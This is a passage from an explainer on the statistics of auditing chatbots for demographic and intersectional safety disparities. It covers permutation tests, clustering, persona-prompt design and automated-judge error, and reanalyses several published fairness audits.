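An auditor who wants to show that a gap exceeds the tolerance, not just that it exists, can require the whole interval to be above 20%.

The table shows these rules applied to possible results under the earlier two-round plan, with 400 new conversations for each of the five worst cells, including cell C. The intervals are exact binomial intervals, with everyone else's rate fixed at 10% for simplicity. The 5% chance of error at each end is divided among the 40 cells in the first round and the five in the second. The adjusted p-value is the chance that at least one cell in that round would do as badly if the chatbot treated everyone alike.

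| Cell | Conversations | Unsafe rate | Adjusted interval | Adjusted p-value | Minimum detectable effect | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 2% (1) | 0% to 17% | 1.0 | 20 points | Disparity below tolerance shown |
| B | 50 | 10% (5) | 2% to 29% | 1.0 | 20 points | Undecided |
| C | 50 | 20% (10) | 7% to 41% | 0.6 | 20 points | Undecided |
| C, new data | 400 | 10% (40) | 7% to 14% | 1.0 | 5 points | Disparity below tolerance shown |
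| D | 50 | 28% (14) | 12% to 50% | 0.01 | 20 points | Disparity shown |

Cell B's observed rate equals the average, but the cell stays undecided because its true rate could be well above 20%. The auditor can tell before the audit, from the minimum detectable effect of 20 points, that most cells will stay undecided. After the audit, the interval is a better guide, and cell A's is low enough to rule out a rate above the tolerance. For cell D, the evidence supports a disparity but leaves its size uncertain, so the auditor should not present 28% as the group's true rate. The invented chatbot treats everyone alike, so cell D would be a false alarm, of a kind that occurs in about one audit in a hundred.

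In a typical first round, 38 or 39 of the 40 cells would be undecided. An auditor who reported only the significant results would usually report no disparities from the same data. With 400 conversations in every cell, or 16,000 in total, the auditor could show that nearly all the cells were within the tolerance.

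## Adapting the shuffle to language model evaluations

Shuffling works in the invented audit because each of the 2,000 conversations comes from a different user. Few tests of language models are that simple. One user may contribute dozens of conversations, and an auditor may run the same question many times, changing the identity written into it. Before shuffling, the auditor has to work out which cases are independent and which labels can be swapped.

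How to adapt the shuffle depends on where the data come from. Some audits use logs of real users. Others write a *persona*, an invented user with stated traits, into each prompt, or ask people from different groups to rate conversations for safety.

| Design | Independent unit | What to shuffle |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of real users | The user | Trait profiles among users; each user's conversations stay together |
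| Personas, each with its own prompts | The persona | Trait profiles among personas; each persona's responses stay together |
| Every prompt run with every persona | The prompt | Persona labels within each prompt |
| Ratings by people from different groups | The rater | Trait profiles among raters who rated the same conversations |

### Many responses from one user or persona

Suppose the 2,000 conversations come from only 200 users with ten conversations each, so every cell of 50 conversations contains five users. Some users keep asking risky questions and others never do, so one user's results tend to be alike. The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between users. It ranges from 0, when a user's results are no more alike than results from different users, to 1, when all of a user's results are the same.

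Let each result have a variance of σ². The variance of the sum of *m* results from one user is their *m* variances plus the covariances of the *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs, each of which is ρσ². Dividing by *m*² gives:

variance of the user's average = (σ²/*m*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

The factor in square brackets is the *design effect*. With ten conversations per user and a correlation of 0.5, it is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the variance is 5.5 times what it would be if the conversations were independent. A cell's standard error rises from 4.2 points to about 10, and its 50 conversations give an estimate about as precise as nine independent ones would.

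Shuffling individual conversations scatters each user's ten results across the cells. Results from the same user tend to be alike, so separating them makes the baseline far too narrow. In a comparison of 100 women with 100 men, a test at the 5% level would raise a false alarm about 40% of the time. If the chatbot treated every group alike, the gap between the highest and lowest rates across the 40 cells would still typically exceed 30 points, but the shuffled gaps would average only 18. If the auditor instead shuffles trait profiles among the 200 users and keeps each user's conversations together, the shuffled gaps become as large as the unshuffled gaps would be under equal treatment.

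Even a weak correlation between cases from the same user or prompt reduces the effective sample size substantially when each supplies many cases. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that with 25 responses per cluster and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so the effective sample size is 29% of the nominal size. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same formula to several texts by one person, and suggests using the average number per person when the numbers differ. The ChatGPT histories that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella studied contain about 12 health conversations per donor. At a correlation of 0.1, those 15,555 conversations would provide as much information as about 7,300 independent ones, and less if a handful of donors account for most of them.

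The shuffle is also more complicated when some users have many more conversations than others, because moving a user with 100 conversations into another cell changes the number of conversations in both cells. The auditor can give every user equal weight by averaging each user's results before comparing cells. If older people use the chatbot more, the auditor can also shuffle only among users with similar numbers of conversations.

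With very few users, no correction works well. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that the usual standard errors for clustered data are too small when there are few clusters. Shuffling whole users limits how small the p-value can be. Six users can be divided into two groups of three in only 20 ways, and each division has a mirror image with the same absolute gap, so the p-value can never fall below 0.1, however many conversations those six people had.

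Likewise, *m* responses from one persona, with correlation ρ between them, have an effective sample size of *m*/(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ), which approaches 1/ρ as *m* grows. At a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size never exceeds two, however many responses are collected from that persona.

The auditor also has to report results in the same unit as the claim. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* describes a developer's safety test that sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and flagged four prompts. That result supports a rate of flagged prompts between 0.33% and 3.09%. A claim about the responses users receive needs a rate per response, but the developer did not publish how many of the 1,640 responses failed.

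### Running every prompt with every persona

Auditors who write their own prompts usually reuse them for every persona. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026), for example, each request for advice appears in eight versions, one for each combination of two ages, two genders and two nationalities. A free shuffle of such data makes the baseline too wide.

Suppose an auditor runs 50 prompts with 40 personas, one for each cell, for a total of 2,000 responses. Five of the prompts are hard, and the chatbot gives unsafe responses to them 91% of the time. For the other 45 the rate is 1%. The overall rate is 10%, as before. Since every persona gets the same five hard prompts, differences in difficulty add nothing to the gaps between personas. The variance of a cell's rate comes only from chance within each prompt:

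(5 × 0.91 × 0.09 + 45 × 0.01 × 0.99) / 50² = 0.00034

This gives a standard error of 1.8 points, compared with 4.2 in the original audit, so the highest and lowest cells should differ by about 8 points by chance. A free shuffle can assign nine hard prompts to one persona and only one to another, which raises the average gap to 18 points. An auditor using it would dismiss a real gap of 16 points as ordinary.

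The remedy is to shuffle the 40 persona labels separately within each prompt. A prompt with 37 unsafe responses keeps all 37 in every shuffle, and only the personas attached to them change. This is the stratified shuffle from the permutation section, with each prompt as a stratum. In the example, fewer than one shuffle in a hundred would reach a gap of 16 points.

One audit can need both a design-effect correction and a shuffle within prompts. *Who Gets Named* (2026) collected 2,400 responses, 20 per prompt, to study when language models name individual people. The correlation within prompts was 0.258, which gives a design effect of 5.90, so for comparisons between different prompts the 2,400 responses were equivalent to only 407 independent ones. Every model answered the same prompts, which should make comparisons between models more precise, but the same adjustment would have made them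 less precise. For those comparisons, the study instead shuffled the outcomes within each prompt 20,000 times. It also calculated the design effect separately within each group of prompts, because a real difference between groups would otherwise be counted as clustering, inflating the design effect and making the difference harder to detect.

If the auditor samples ten responses for each pairing of prompt and persona, the shuffle should move all ten together. Otherwise, if the model reacts oddly to one persona in one prompt, the test counts that oddity ten times.

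A spurious effect can appear when groups receive different material. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), racial bias at first appeared to depend on how the auditor worded the instructions. The effect vanished when the analysis compared the wordings on the same applications, and it stayed at zero in a new run that gave every application the same mix of groups.

A within-prompt shuffle tests only whether the particular descriptions in the audit make a difference. To draw a conclusion about a group, the auditor needs several descriptions per cell, each run on all the prompts, and can then shuffle whole descriptions among the cells. If "Maria, 67" is the only persona for women over 60, the auditor cannot tell whether a difference comes from the group or from something else in the description, such as the name Maria. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* makes the same point about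 benchmarks that draw all their questions in a category from one source.

### Ratings by people from different groups

When people rate conversations for safety, a gap between groups shows a difference in how they judge the chatbot, not in how it treats them. The gap still matters because developers use such ratings to define what counts as unsafe. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and a chatbot that replies "Great!". Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called the conversation unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 white raters.

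Each rating depends on both the rater and the conversation, since some raters are strict about everything and some conversations alarm nearly everyone. Homan and colleagues account for both with a multilevel model that has a separate term for each rater and each conversation, plus terms for the raters' traits.

Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, analysed 350 chatbot conversations, each rated by the same 104 people. They shuffled complete demographic profiles among the raters and kept each person's ratings together. A strict rater therefore stays strict in every shuffle, and every shuffled group still rates the same conversations. The data contain 582,400 separate safety judgements, but the precision of the result for white men is determined by the number of raters in that group, which is nine.

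The study measured how much members of a group agree with one another and with outsiders. Five combinations of race and gender differed significantly from the shuffled data on at least one measure. After a Benjamini-Hochberg correction, only Latina women and white men still did, on one measure each. These results are also less certain than they look, because the p-values are one-sided and the side depends on whether the real value falls above or below the shuffled median. A group that does not differ therefore has a 10% chance of a p-value below 0.05. Doubling the p-values would correct this.

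The shuffle is simplest when every rater rates every item. *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (2024) shuffled political leaning and demographics among raters in the same way, but in one of its data sets the number of raters per item ranged from 5 to 60. In Homan and colleagues' first round of data, the mix of American and Indian raters varied across conversations, so the team had the same 990 conversations rated again. If Indian raters happened to see the worst conversations, they would report more harm even while judging exactly as Americans do. An auditor whose raters saw different conversations should shuffle profiles only among people who rated the same ones.

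### More responses do not replace more wordings

Persona tests let auditors enlarge small cells. An auditor who has only ten conversations with Hispanic women over 80 can generate another thousand. But responses to the same prompt share its peculiarities, and repeating the prompt does not average them out.

Suppose a group's unsafe rate averages 10% and varies across prompt wordings with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. With *k* wordings and *n* responses in total, the variance of the group's measured rate, in squared percentage points, is 16/*k* + 884/*n*. The 884 is the variance of a single response minus the 16 due to wording.

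| Wordings | Responses per wording | Total responses | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 5.8 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 4.4 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 4.2 |
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 1.1 |

Fifty responses, each to a different prompt wording, are nearly as informative as 1,000 responses to a single wording. Using the same wordings for all groups cancels any effect that a wording has equally on every group, but a wording can also affect some groups more than others.

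*BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) tested how much a model's score depends on the prompt template, using 200 statements of stereotypes, eight models and 360 templates. It compared two ways of using 200 responses per model. One put all 200 statements into a single template, and the other drew 200 random pairings of statement and template. The single-template score differed from the score across all templates by 10.63 points on average, and the random-pairing score differed by 1.86. The templates also varied the task and the role that the model played, so rewording alone would probably matter less. In a separate test with five equivalent questions, the model's choice changed for 17.1% of the pairings of model and statement. Some of that is ordinary randomness, since the choice changed in 10.5% of cases across three different wordings and in 6.3% across three identical calls.

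Rewording the prompts can also reverse a finding. Rahul and colleagues tested 12 models with their original prompts and two rewordings. With the original prompts, seven models attributed less anxiety to queer transgender personas than expected from the separate labels. That number fell to five with one rewording and to one with the other.

### When any edit changes the answer

The null hypothesis of a persona test is that the identity makes no difference to the output. That is almost certainly false, because changing any word can shift a language model's answers slightly. With enough responses, the shuffle will correctly reject the null hypothesis, but the cause could be the length or rarity of a word rather than prejudice. Setting a tolerance helps exclude trivial gaps, but to interpret larger ones, the auditor needs to know how much a harmless edit changes the output.

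In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. Paraphrasing a single sentence changed 14.1% of the answers, so the gender result is not strong evidence of bias on its own. The researchers then reanalysed a study that had reported sensitivity to patients' gender and to writing style. When they matched each paraphrase to the original edit by the share of text changed, only 5 of 120 tests still showed a significantly larger effect than paraphrasing.

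This does not show that the models are fair. Paraphrases may push answers in random directions, while a change of gender could push most of them the same way and harm one group. The flip rate would be the same in both cases. Yang and colleagues did find gender bias when they looked at direction in a task that infers people's occupations from their biographies. A comparison of unsafe rates already accounts for direction, so random flips tend to cancel across many prompts, but a word that pushes the answers the same way in every prompt is still a danger.

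Another control puts a neutral word where the identity would go. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing*, used "standing" in a task where models choose between answers. They measured the change in F1, an accuracy score that runs from 0 to 1, and averaged it over five models:

| Added word | Change in F1 | Change beyond "standing" |
|---|---|---|
| White | +0.025 | +0.033 |
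| Black | +0.102 | +0.110 |
| Standing | −0.008 | 0 |

The control makes it unlikely that the effect of "Black" comes merely from adding a word. The evidence is weaker for "White", because adding the control word, "standing", changed the score by anywhere from −0.036 to +0.022 in individual models. In the two Qwen models, both identity words had almost no effect beyond that of the control.

An auditor needs more than one neutral word to measure how much their effects vary, and could try 19. If the identity word were no different from the rest, it would have a one-in-20 chance of causing the largest shift, so that result would have a p-value of 0.05. The neutral words have to be plausible in the same place and about as common as the identity word. Otherwise, the comparison will also reflect how unusual the words are.

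### Several ways to signal an identity

Real users seldom state their age, gender and ethnicity. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) compared six cues that convey a user's trait to a model, using seven models. Four cues were a name or an explicit statement, placed in either the user's message or the system prompt, which holds the developer's instructions. The other two were earlier conversations, written by real people or generated by a language model. They made 24 comparisons for each cue, covering eight tasks and three traits.

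A name in the system prompt produced significant differences between personas in one of 24 comparisons, while an explicit statement in the user's message did so in 20. Conversations written by real people, probably the most realistic cue, did so in nine. In seven of those nine, no other cue produced the same pattern of differences. On some tasks, the gap between Black and white personas changed direction depending on the cue. The researchers suggest that a model may treat an explicit statement as a request to tailor the answer.

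These counts are approximate because the significance test treated every response as independent. Sampling three responses per prompt makes such a test too lenient, while asking every persona the same questions makes it too strict. The choice of cue still clearly matters. An auditor who uses only explicit statements may overstate how differently the model treats real users, and one who uses only names may miss differences that appear once the model has more information about the user.

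Weeber and colleagues tested one trait at a time. Cues for combinations of traits are harder to control, since a single name can suggest gender, ethnicity, age and class. The auditor can run several cues for each cell and report the results for each cue separately, because a pooled result would depend on how many cues of each kind the auditor happened to include.

### Changing two labels at a time

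To test whether two traits interact, the auditor can write four versions of the same prompt. In a *counterfactual quartet*, one version has neither changed label, two have one each, and the last has both. Suppose a grader assigns these harm scores to the chatbot's answers:

| | Under 60 | Over 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Man | 20 | 30 |
| Woman | 25 | 45 |

The interaction contrast is 45 − 25 − 30 + 20 = 10 points. The rest of the persona is the same in all four versions, so its effect cancels. Each label's separate effect also cancels, even if it comes from the wording and not the identity, because each label appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign.

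The remaining effect of the two labels together can still include a reaction to an unusual pairing of words, so Rahul and colleagues compare the other quartets with one whose two label changes should interact little. It changes "adult" to "senior citizen" and "middle class" to "upper middle class". They make this comparison in two ways, by flipping signs at random and by resampling the base personas, the starting descriptions from which they build the quartets. The independent unit is therefore the base persona, not the single response.

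Quartets are especially useful for rare combinations. The main sample of 10,000 personas had too few cases to test 47 combinations of caste and class, but a quartet that changed Brahmin to Dalit and rich to poor revealed an interaction between the two. However, quartets cover only the pairs of labels that the auditor chooses to test.

### Rounded answers and shared templates

Models often answer on a short scale, such as 1 to 5, and rounding to that scale can create an interaction where none existed. In an example from Rahul and colleagues, a persona has a hidden score of 2.2, each of two traits adds 0.2, and the answer changes from 2 to 3 at a score of 2.5. Either trait alone gives 2.4, which rounds to 2, but together they give 2.6, which rounds to 3. The answer changes only when the traits are combined, even though their effects on the hidden score just add.

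They measured the consequences in 150 synthetic data sets whose hidden scores had no interactions. After rounding, their test, which keeps the effects of single traits, falsely flagged at least one cell in 20.0% of the data sets, four times the 5% target. This rate does not count flags in cells where rounding alone created a detectable interaction, about three cells per data set. Under their preregistered plan, which counts every flag as false, the rate was 40.0%. The published alternatives they tried did worse, flagging at least one cell in at least 73% of data sets.

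They traced the problem to rounding in a further check. When they kept the rounded noise but made the expected answers exactly additive, the test raised a false flag in 4.7% of 2,600 data sets. So the test works as intended, but the interactions it detects in the answers may not exist in whatever the answers measure. They recommend confirming single flags with an ordinal model, which treats answers as ordered categories. A "safe" or "unsafe" verdict is an even coarser scale, so a safety audit can have the same problem when a grader turns degrees of harm into a yes or no.

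Shared templates can also make a test produce too many false positives. Rahul and colleagues placed each persona in one of 50 everyday scenes. In all 13 open models, the largest effect of a scene on individual questionnaire answers exceeded the largest effect of an identity. Personas in the same scene therefore have related errors, but their test assumes that errors are independent. When the researchers ignored the scenes, the family-wise error rate reached 23.5% in one model.

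One response is to flip the signs of all the errors in a template together, just as an auditor would move all of a user's conversations together. This preserves the dependence within each template but leaves only about 215 independent signs, compared with 10,000 when each persona has its own. The error rate ranged from 1.0% to 9.5% across settings. Adding the template to the regression worked about as well, with error rates of 3.5% to 9.0%, and kept the personas as separate units. Almost every cell previously flagged in the real answers stayed significant. Adding the template seems the better choice for most persona audits, provided the auditor assigns templates to personas at random.

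### Errors made by an automated judge

Large audits usually use another language model to judge which responses are unsafe. Suppose the judge catches 80% of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. A true rate of 10% then appears as 0.8 × 10 + 0.05 × 90 = 12.5%, and a true rate of 20% appears as 20%. If the judge has the same error rates for every group, it shrinks a true gap of 10 points to 7.5 but does not create a gap where none exists.

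A judge whose error rates differ between groups is a more serious problem than one that errs equally for everyone. Suppose it catches 80% of unsafe responses in every group, but wrongly flags 10% of safe responses to women over 60 and 5% of safe responses to everyone else. If the true unsafe rate is 10% for both, the measured rate will be 17% for women over 60 and 12.5% for everyone else. The shuffle cannot detect this error, because the group labels really are related to the recorded results. Collecting more data makes the false gap more statistically significant.

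Asking the same judge again adds little information, because a judge that misreads a response once will probably misread it again. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), models judged each item ten times. The correlation between the repeated judgements ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so the ten provided only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent judgements.

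Agreement with people or with a second judge is more informative, but it should be compared with a baseline. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to score bias in text that ten models had written, before and after adding one of four identity words. Human raters agreed with GPT-5.2 on whether the word raised or lowered the score in 35 of 40 comparisons, and a second model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, matched it in 32. But GPT-5.2's scores rose in 32 of the 40, so a judge that always reported an increase would also have matched it 32 times. DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched only five of GPT-5.2's eight decreases.

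An auditor can reduce errors that depend on the group by removing the persona from the text before the judge sees it. But this removes relevant information when safety depends on who is asking. In *Safe for Whom?*, for example, the same advice scored much lower when the grader was told that the user was vulnerable. In such cases, people should check a random sample of the judge's decisions in each group, including responses that it called safe. Checking only flagged responses would reveal false alarms but not the harms that the judge missed.

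## What corrected audits of language models have found

In their November 2026 audit of Indian personas, Rahul and colleagues applied an ordinary shuffle and an additive null to the same answers from 13 open models and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. They tested 738 pairs of identity values, such as "transgender person" and "senior citizen". Each pair was shared by at least 50 of the 10,000 personas. They targeted a family-wise error rate of 5% with both methods.

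The single-attribute baseline with an ordinary shuffle flagged 52 of the 738 cells in an average open model. The additive test, whose null data keep each trait's own effect, flagged 22. About nine cells were on both lists. An auditor who reported the baseline's 52 cells as interactions would therefore have included about 43 that the additive test did not flag and missed about 13 that it did. The total of 52 is not evidence of interactions either, because the same method flagged an average of 66 cells in synthetic data that had no interactions.

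The shuffle missed one of the strongest interactions. The additive test flagged heterosexual transgender personas in all 13 open models, but the shuffle flagged them in only one. In ten of the models, these personas were no farther from the average on individual questionnaire items than the more extreme of their two traits, so the single-attribute baseline could not flag them.

The additive test flagged more cells when it used individual items instead of nine summary scores, with 55 in the average open model. Rounding answers to a short scale probably explains only a small part of the 55, since it created about three detectable interactions per synthetic data set.

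### Gender identity and sexual orientation

The largest interactions in every model were between gender identity and sexual orientation. The 12 cells that combine these traits account for under 2% of the cells tested but a third of all flags. Besides heterosexual transgender personas, the test flagged queer transgender personas in all 13 open models and queer men in 12. It also flagged all three cells in DeepSeek.

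These three findings overlap. When Rahul and colleagues added the effect for queer transgender personas to the additive model and retested the other cells, queer men remained significant in only four of the 12 models. When they added the effect for queer men instead, queer transgender personas remained significant in all 13.

The shifts are small. A typical model gave queer transgender personas an anxiety score 0.28 points lower than expected from their two labels, on a scale from 0 to 21. It also rated them as slightly more extraverted and agreeable than expected. The test can detect such small shifts because about 830 personas share each combination of gender identity and orientation, and because the shifts add up across many questions. The drop in anxiety depended on the wording of the prompts, but the interactions were more stable. At least two of four key cells remained significant in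 10 of 12 models with one rewording and in 8 with the other.

Five of the models also rated a fresh sample of 5,000 personas, and about half of the flagged cells were significant again. The other half could still be real, because the fresh sample was half the size of the original and a real interaction that had barely passed the first test would usually fail the second. When the researchers used the individual items, all three main cells reappeared in all five models. They treat a pattern across a whole table as a finding, but a single weak cell only as a reason to investigate further.

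### Caste and class

No cell involving caste was significant in more than four of the 13 open models, but these cells were too small for that result to show an absence of caste disparities. The audit used 31 caste and community labels, so the average combination of caste and class had about 54 personas. Its standard error is almost four times that of a cell with 830 personas.

The counterfactual quartets produced a different result. The table shows the median size of each interaction across the open models, relative to the comparison quartet in the last row.

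| Labels changed | Relative size | Models in which it exceeded the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Man to transgender person, heterosexual to queer | 5.0 | 13 of 13 |
| Brahmin to Dalit, rich to poor working class | 4.5 | 12 of 13 |
| Man to woman, heterosexual to queer | 1.4 | 5 of 13 |
| Adult to senior citizen, middle to upper middle class | 1.0 | (comparison) |

The interaction between caste and class was nearly as large as the one between gender identity and orientation, which the main test had found in every model. The main test had too little data to detect the caste and class interaction. The evidence covers only Brahmin versus Dalit and rich versus poor, so results could differ for other castes.

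The caste effect is not clearly harmful. Models tended to rate poor Dalit personas as more conscientious, less extraverted and less neurotic than the labels predict. Ratings of anxiety and depression rose in some models and fell in others.

The audit measured only the traits that models attribute to people, not how the models give advice or refuse requests. It is also unclear whether the models attribute coherent traits. In a typical model, the answers to the openness questions had a reliability of 0.35, below the minimum of 0.7 that researchers commonly look for. The audit shows that the choice of null changes the findings, but it provides little evidence about which users a chatbot puts at risk.

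### Audits closer to safety

Four other audits measured outcomes closer to safety, or how people judge it:

- *Safe for Whom?* scored advice for users of differing vulnerability.
- Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, counted refusals to write hateful content about different groups.
- Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, compared personas on a knowledge test and in salary advice.
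- Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2024), in *Intersectionality in AI Safety*, modelled how people from different groups rate the safety of conversations.

| Audit | Cases per group | Comparisons | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Safe for Whom?* | 72 pairings of question and user | 18 | Wilcoxon | 16 significant |
| Khorramrouz and Levy | 800 prompts (400 for combined groups) | 41 single and 24 combined groups | Chi-square | Differences for all but one pairing of model and trait |
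| Sorokovikova and colleagues, knowledge | 100 questions | 720 | McNemar | 5 significant, 2 after correction |
| Sorokovikova and colleagues, salaries | 30 answers | 400 | Mann-Whitney | 111 significant |
| Homan and colleagues | 7 to 48 raters per ethnic group | 21 combinations with gender or age | Multilevel model | 2 intervals exclude zero |

These audits used ordinary tests or, for the raters, a multilevel model. Of the five, only the audit of Indian personas used a baseline for the largest result across all groups, and it did not measure safety. None of the audits that measured safety outcomes, therefore, used the permutation baseline described earlier.

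### The same advice for different users

*Safe for Whom?*, a paper published in conference proceedings in July 2026, tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on general questions about health and money that contained nothing about the user. Another model, o3, then scored each answer from 1 to 7 for safety, once for a generic user and again for invented users of low, medium and high vulnerability. One answer on losing weight recommended regular weigh-ins and eating less than the body burns. That is ordinary advice for most adults, but it is dangerous for one of the invented users, a 17-year-old recovering from anorexia.

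Across models and topics, average scores ranged from 5.1 to 5.8 for low-vulnerability users and from 2.8 to 3.2 for high-vulnerability users. The 18 tests compared the scores for each type of user with those for a generic user. A Bonferroni correction would lower the number of significant results from 16 to 15, and all six results for high-vulnerability users would remain significant.

The reported p-values, many below one in a trillion, are still too small to take literally. Within a topic, each vulnerability level had only three invented users for each of four themes, and every user was scored on the same six questions. To compare high with low vulnerability, an auditor could shuffle whole users within each theme. Three high and three low labels can be assigned to six users in 20 ways, so the four themes give 20⁴, or 160,000, arrangements. Even if every high-vulnerability user scored below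 every low-vulnerability user, the two-sided p-value could not fall below about 0.00001. A p-value that small would still be strong evidence, and the observed gaps of 2.3 to 2.6 points are large.

Each model gave every user the same answers, so the gap arose entirely because the users faced different risks. A permutation test would correctly reject the hypothesis that vulnerability makes no difference to the scores. But a developer who took this as proof of unequal treatment would look for the wrong fix, because the problem in this case is that the models treated everyone alike.

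When the prompt included five facts about a highly vulnerable user, the difference between the generic and user-specific scores for health advice fell from roughly two points to between 1.3 and 1.4.

The main weakness is the judge, whose scores no experts checked. The profiles it read were written by professionals asked to invent vulnerable people, and it may have lowered its scores at any sign of vulnerability, whether or not the advice was dangerous. The profiles also differ in many traits at once, including income, health and family, so the results cannot show which traits matter or whether they interact.

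### Accuracy by user background

Poole-Dayan and colleagues, the MIT researchers who found that Claude 3 Opus refused less-educated non-native speakers more often, also measured accuracy. According to Help Net Security's news report on the study, *LLMs change their answers based on who's asking*, they tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B on science questions and on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. On TruthfulQA, all three models were less accurate when a biography described a less-educated user. The drops tended to be largest when the user was also a non-native speaker.

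The drop would be largest for people with both traits even if the two effects were separate and simply added together. Kabbara, one of the researchers, said that the effects "compound in concerning ways", but Help Net Security gives neither the separate drops nor their margins of error, so its readers cannot tell whether the traits interact.

### Refusals by the group named in the prompt

Khorramrouz and Levy studied the groups that prompts target rather than the users who write them. They inserted the names of 41 groups into the same 800 requests for demeaning or hateful text. Models should refuse these requests, so a lower refusal rate means less protection for the group. They tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced.

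Refusal rates differed significantly between groups for every model and trait except gender in GPT-4o, where the p-value was 0.087. That exception may come from the choice of test. A chi-square test doesn't account for every group having the same prompts, which makes it too strict. A permutation test that shuffles the group names within each prompt would have been more sensitive.

The rankings warrant more caution, especially the ranking of 21 nationalities. Mexicans were among the three nationalities with the highest refusal rates in every model. If the three models ranked nationalities at random, at least one nationality would appear in the top three of every model about 6% of the time, so this result alone is weak evidence. The evidence for religion is far stronger. Jews and Muslims had the highest refusal rates of ten religious groups in every model, and three random rankings would have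 the same top two only about once in 2,000 times. Random ranking is a crude null hypothesis, though, because all the models received the same prompts and could have responded similarly to their wording.

For the combined groups, Khorramrouz and Levy mostly chose traits with especially high or low refusal rates. When both traits had high rates, as with Mexican transgender men, the combined rate usually fell between the two, whereas it would be higher than both if the effects added. This could be a real interaction, in which the second label adds little once the first has triggered a refusal. But refusal rates cannot exceed 100%, which limits how much any second trait can add. The single-trait rates may also be slightly too high, because Khorramrouz and Levy chose those traits for their extreme results.

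Prompts that combined a highly refused trait with a rarely refused one usually had a refusal rate that was not significantly different from that of prompts with the highly refused trait alone. The researchers describe these rates as similar, but the samples are too small to establish that. At a refusal rate of about 72%, the smallest difference that an ordinary comparison between a group of 400 prompts and a group of 800 can reliably detect is nearly eight percentage points.

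The counts of full refusals are fairly reliable because the automated labels closely matched human annotators' labels. The automated labels were often wrong about whether a compliant answer included a disclaimer, so differences between full compliance and compliance with a disclaimer are much less certain.

### Knowledge tests and salary advice

Sorokovikova and colleagues assigned models personas such as "You are a female" or "You are a migrant", then gave them questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. They compared pairs of personas within three sets (sex, ethnicity and type of migrant) across four models and 18 subjects, for a total of 720 tests. At the 5% level, chance could produce up to 36 significant results. They found five, of which two remained significant after a Bonferroni correction for the number of pairs within each set.

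The low count fits the researchers' view that the differences are mostly random, but it also reflects how little each test could detect. McNemar's test uses only the questions that exactly one of the two personas answers correctly. The exact version requires at least six such questions out of 100, all favoring the same persona, to give a p-value below 0.05. After correction for all 720 tests, the minimum is 15. The tests would therefore miss a consistent difference of three or four points in every subject, although pooling the 1,800 questions could reveal it.

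The pattern changed when the persona belonged to the user and the model graded the user's answer. In every significant difference, models were more likely to accept an answer from a woman than from a man, even when it was wrong. The researchers did not correct these results because each test compared only one pair of personas. But four models, 18 subjects and both right and wrong answers made 144 such tests, so the consistent direction of the differences is better evidence than any single result.

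In salary advice, 111 of 400 comparisons between personas were significant, while chance would explain only about 20 at the 5% level. Models often advised women to ask for less than men and refugees to ask for less than expatriates, which could cost users money. The evidence is narrow because each comparison repeats a single wording 30 times per persona and covers only jobs in Denver.

The researchers then combined the traits with the highest average recommended salaries into one persona and those with the lowest into another. In 35 of 40 comparisons, the models advised a "male Asian expatriate" to ask for significantly more than a "female Hispanic refugee". The researchers say that the bias tends to compound, but they didn't test the intermediate combinations, such as a female Asian expatriate, that they would have needed to test for an interaction.

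### How different groups rate safety

Before these audits of models, researchers had looked for combined effects among the people who rate chatbot safety. Homan and colleagues analysed 101,286 ratings of 1,340 conversations. The ratings came from only about 250 people, including 24 Asian, 11 multiracial and 10 Indigenous raters.

The study reports strong intersectional effects, but a model that combined ethnicity with other traits had "roughly the same predictive power" as one that only added their effects. Of the 21 terms that combined ethnicity with being a woman or with age, two had 95% intervals that excluded zero, and chance alone would typically produce about one. One of the two suggests that Asian women (excluding South Asians) were less likely to call a conversation unsafe than the separate effects of ethnicity and gender would predict. The other concerns age among the seven raters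 whose ethnicity was recorded as "other".

The most striking claim is that Indigenous raters with no more than a high-school education were 3.12 times as likely as white raters to report unsafe content, but the 95% interval runs from 0.79 to 15.71. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a somewhat lower rate than white raters' to a far higher one. The study had only ten Indigenous raters, too few for any statistical method to give a precise answer.

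These results are compatible with the permutation test by Prabhakaran and colleagues, in which only Latina women and white men stood out after correction. That test measured how much people agree, while this study measured how often they call a conversation unsafe. But neither firmly supports a list of groups with distinctive views of safety.

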